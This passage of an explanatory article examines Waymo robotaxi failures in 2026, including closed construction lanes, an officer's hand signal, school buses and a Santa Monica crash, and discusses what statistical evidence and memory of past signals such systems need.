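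Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car enters a closed lane in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, for example, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, according to the rule of three. It could stage many of these on a test track or in simulation, but 3,000 passes through the same layout of cones would not count as 3,000 independent tests.

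Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if the incidents were independent, a collision chance as high as 24 per cent per incident would be consistent with this record, and they were not fully independent, since several cars failed in the same place. When thousands of cars run the same software, each may make the same mistake until someone closes the road to them or changes the program, whereas a human driver who misreads a set of cones is usually one among many who read them correctly.

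### An officer's hand signal

Waymo filed another recall, 26E087, on the same day as the one for closed lanes, this time for intersections where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

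The officer's instruction still applied after the officer had disappeared from view. It was part of the state because it affected what the car should do next, but it wasn't in the latest camera images. A policy that responds only to what it currently sees would make this mistake even if it recognised every hand signal perfectly. Waymo's system may not work that way, and the published account doesn't explain why its software failed to keep waiting. More pictures of officers would help a car recognise the signal, but this car also needed to remember it.

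### Misread scenes and lost margins

Nearly all of these failures were problems with unfamiliar scenes. The cars could have stayed behind a school bus, kept out of a closed lane or waited for an officer without hard braking or a skilful swerve, so better training in recovering from skids would not have helped. Flooding is a partial exception because a car that enters deep water can lose control, but even then the failure began while the car could still stop.

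But the word "unfamiliar" covers several different faults. In some of the construction zones, the software didn't recognise what it saw. On the flooded road, it detected the hazard but responded wrongly. At the school buses, it stopped correctly but then moved off because another rule took priority. A detector that warns only of unusual images might have caught some of the construction zones, but it could easily have missed the school buses. After California's ban, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco similarly said that automated cars can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

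The repeated failures support Koopman's doubt that retraining on a known problem always fixes it, but they don't prove that the fixes achieved nothing. The cars may now handle many construction zones that they would have mishandled in May. Waymo's recall filings don't say how many zones or school buses its cars handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether the failure rate has fallen.

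This record is also not a test of behaviour cloning alone, because Waymo combines recorded human driving with simulation, reinforcement learning, detailed maps and help from remote staff. The low crash rate on city streets reflects that whole approach, and a policy that only copied human drivers might do much worse. The failures do not show that imitation was at fault. The school-bus problem came from the interaction between a new prediction method and an older feature for keeping out of the way, and Waymo has not said how it trained either.

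One crash shows how a car's room to stop depends on earlier caution. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, and claims that a human could not have slowed down as quickly. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but Understanding AI points out that a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at up to about 15.9 mph, so if the car had been travelling at 15 mph and had started braking at the same point, it would not have reached the child.
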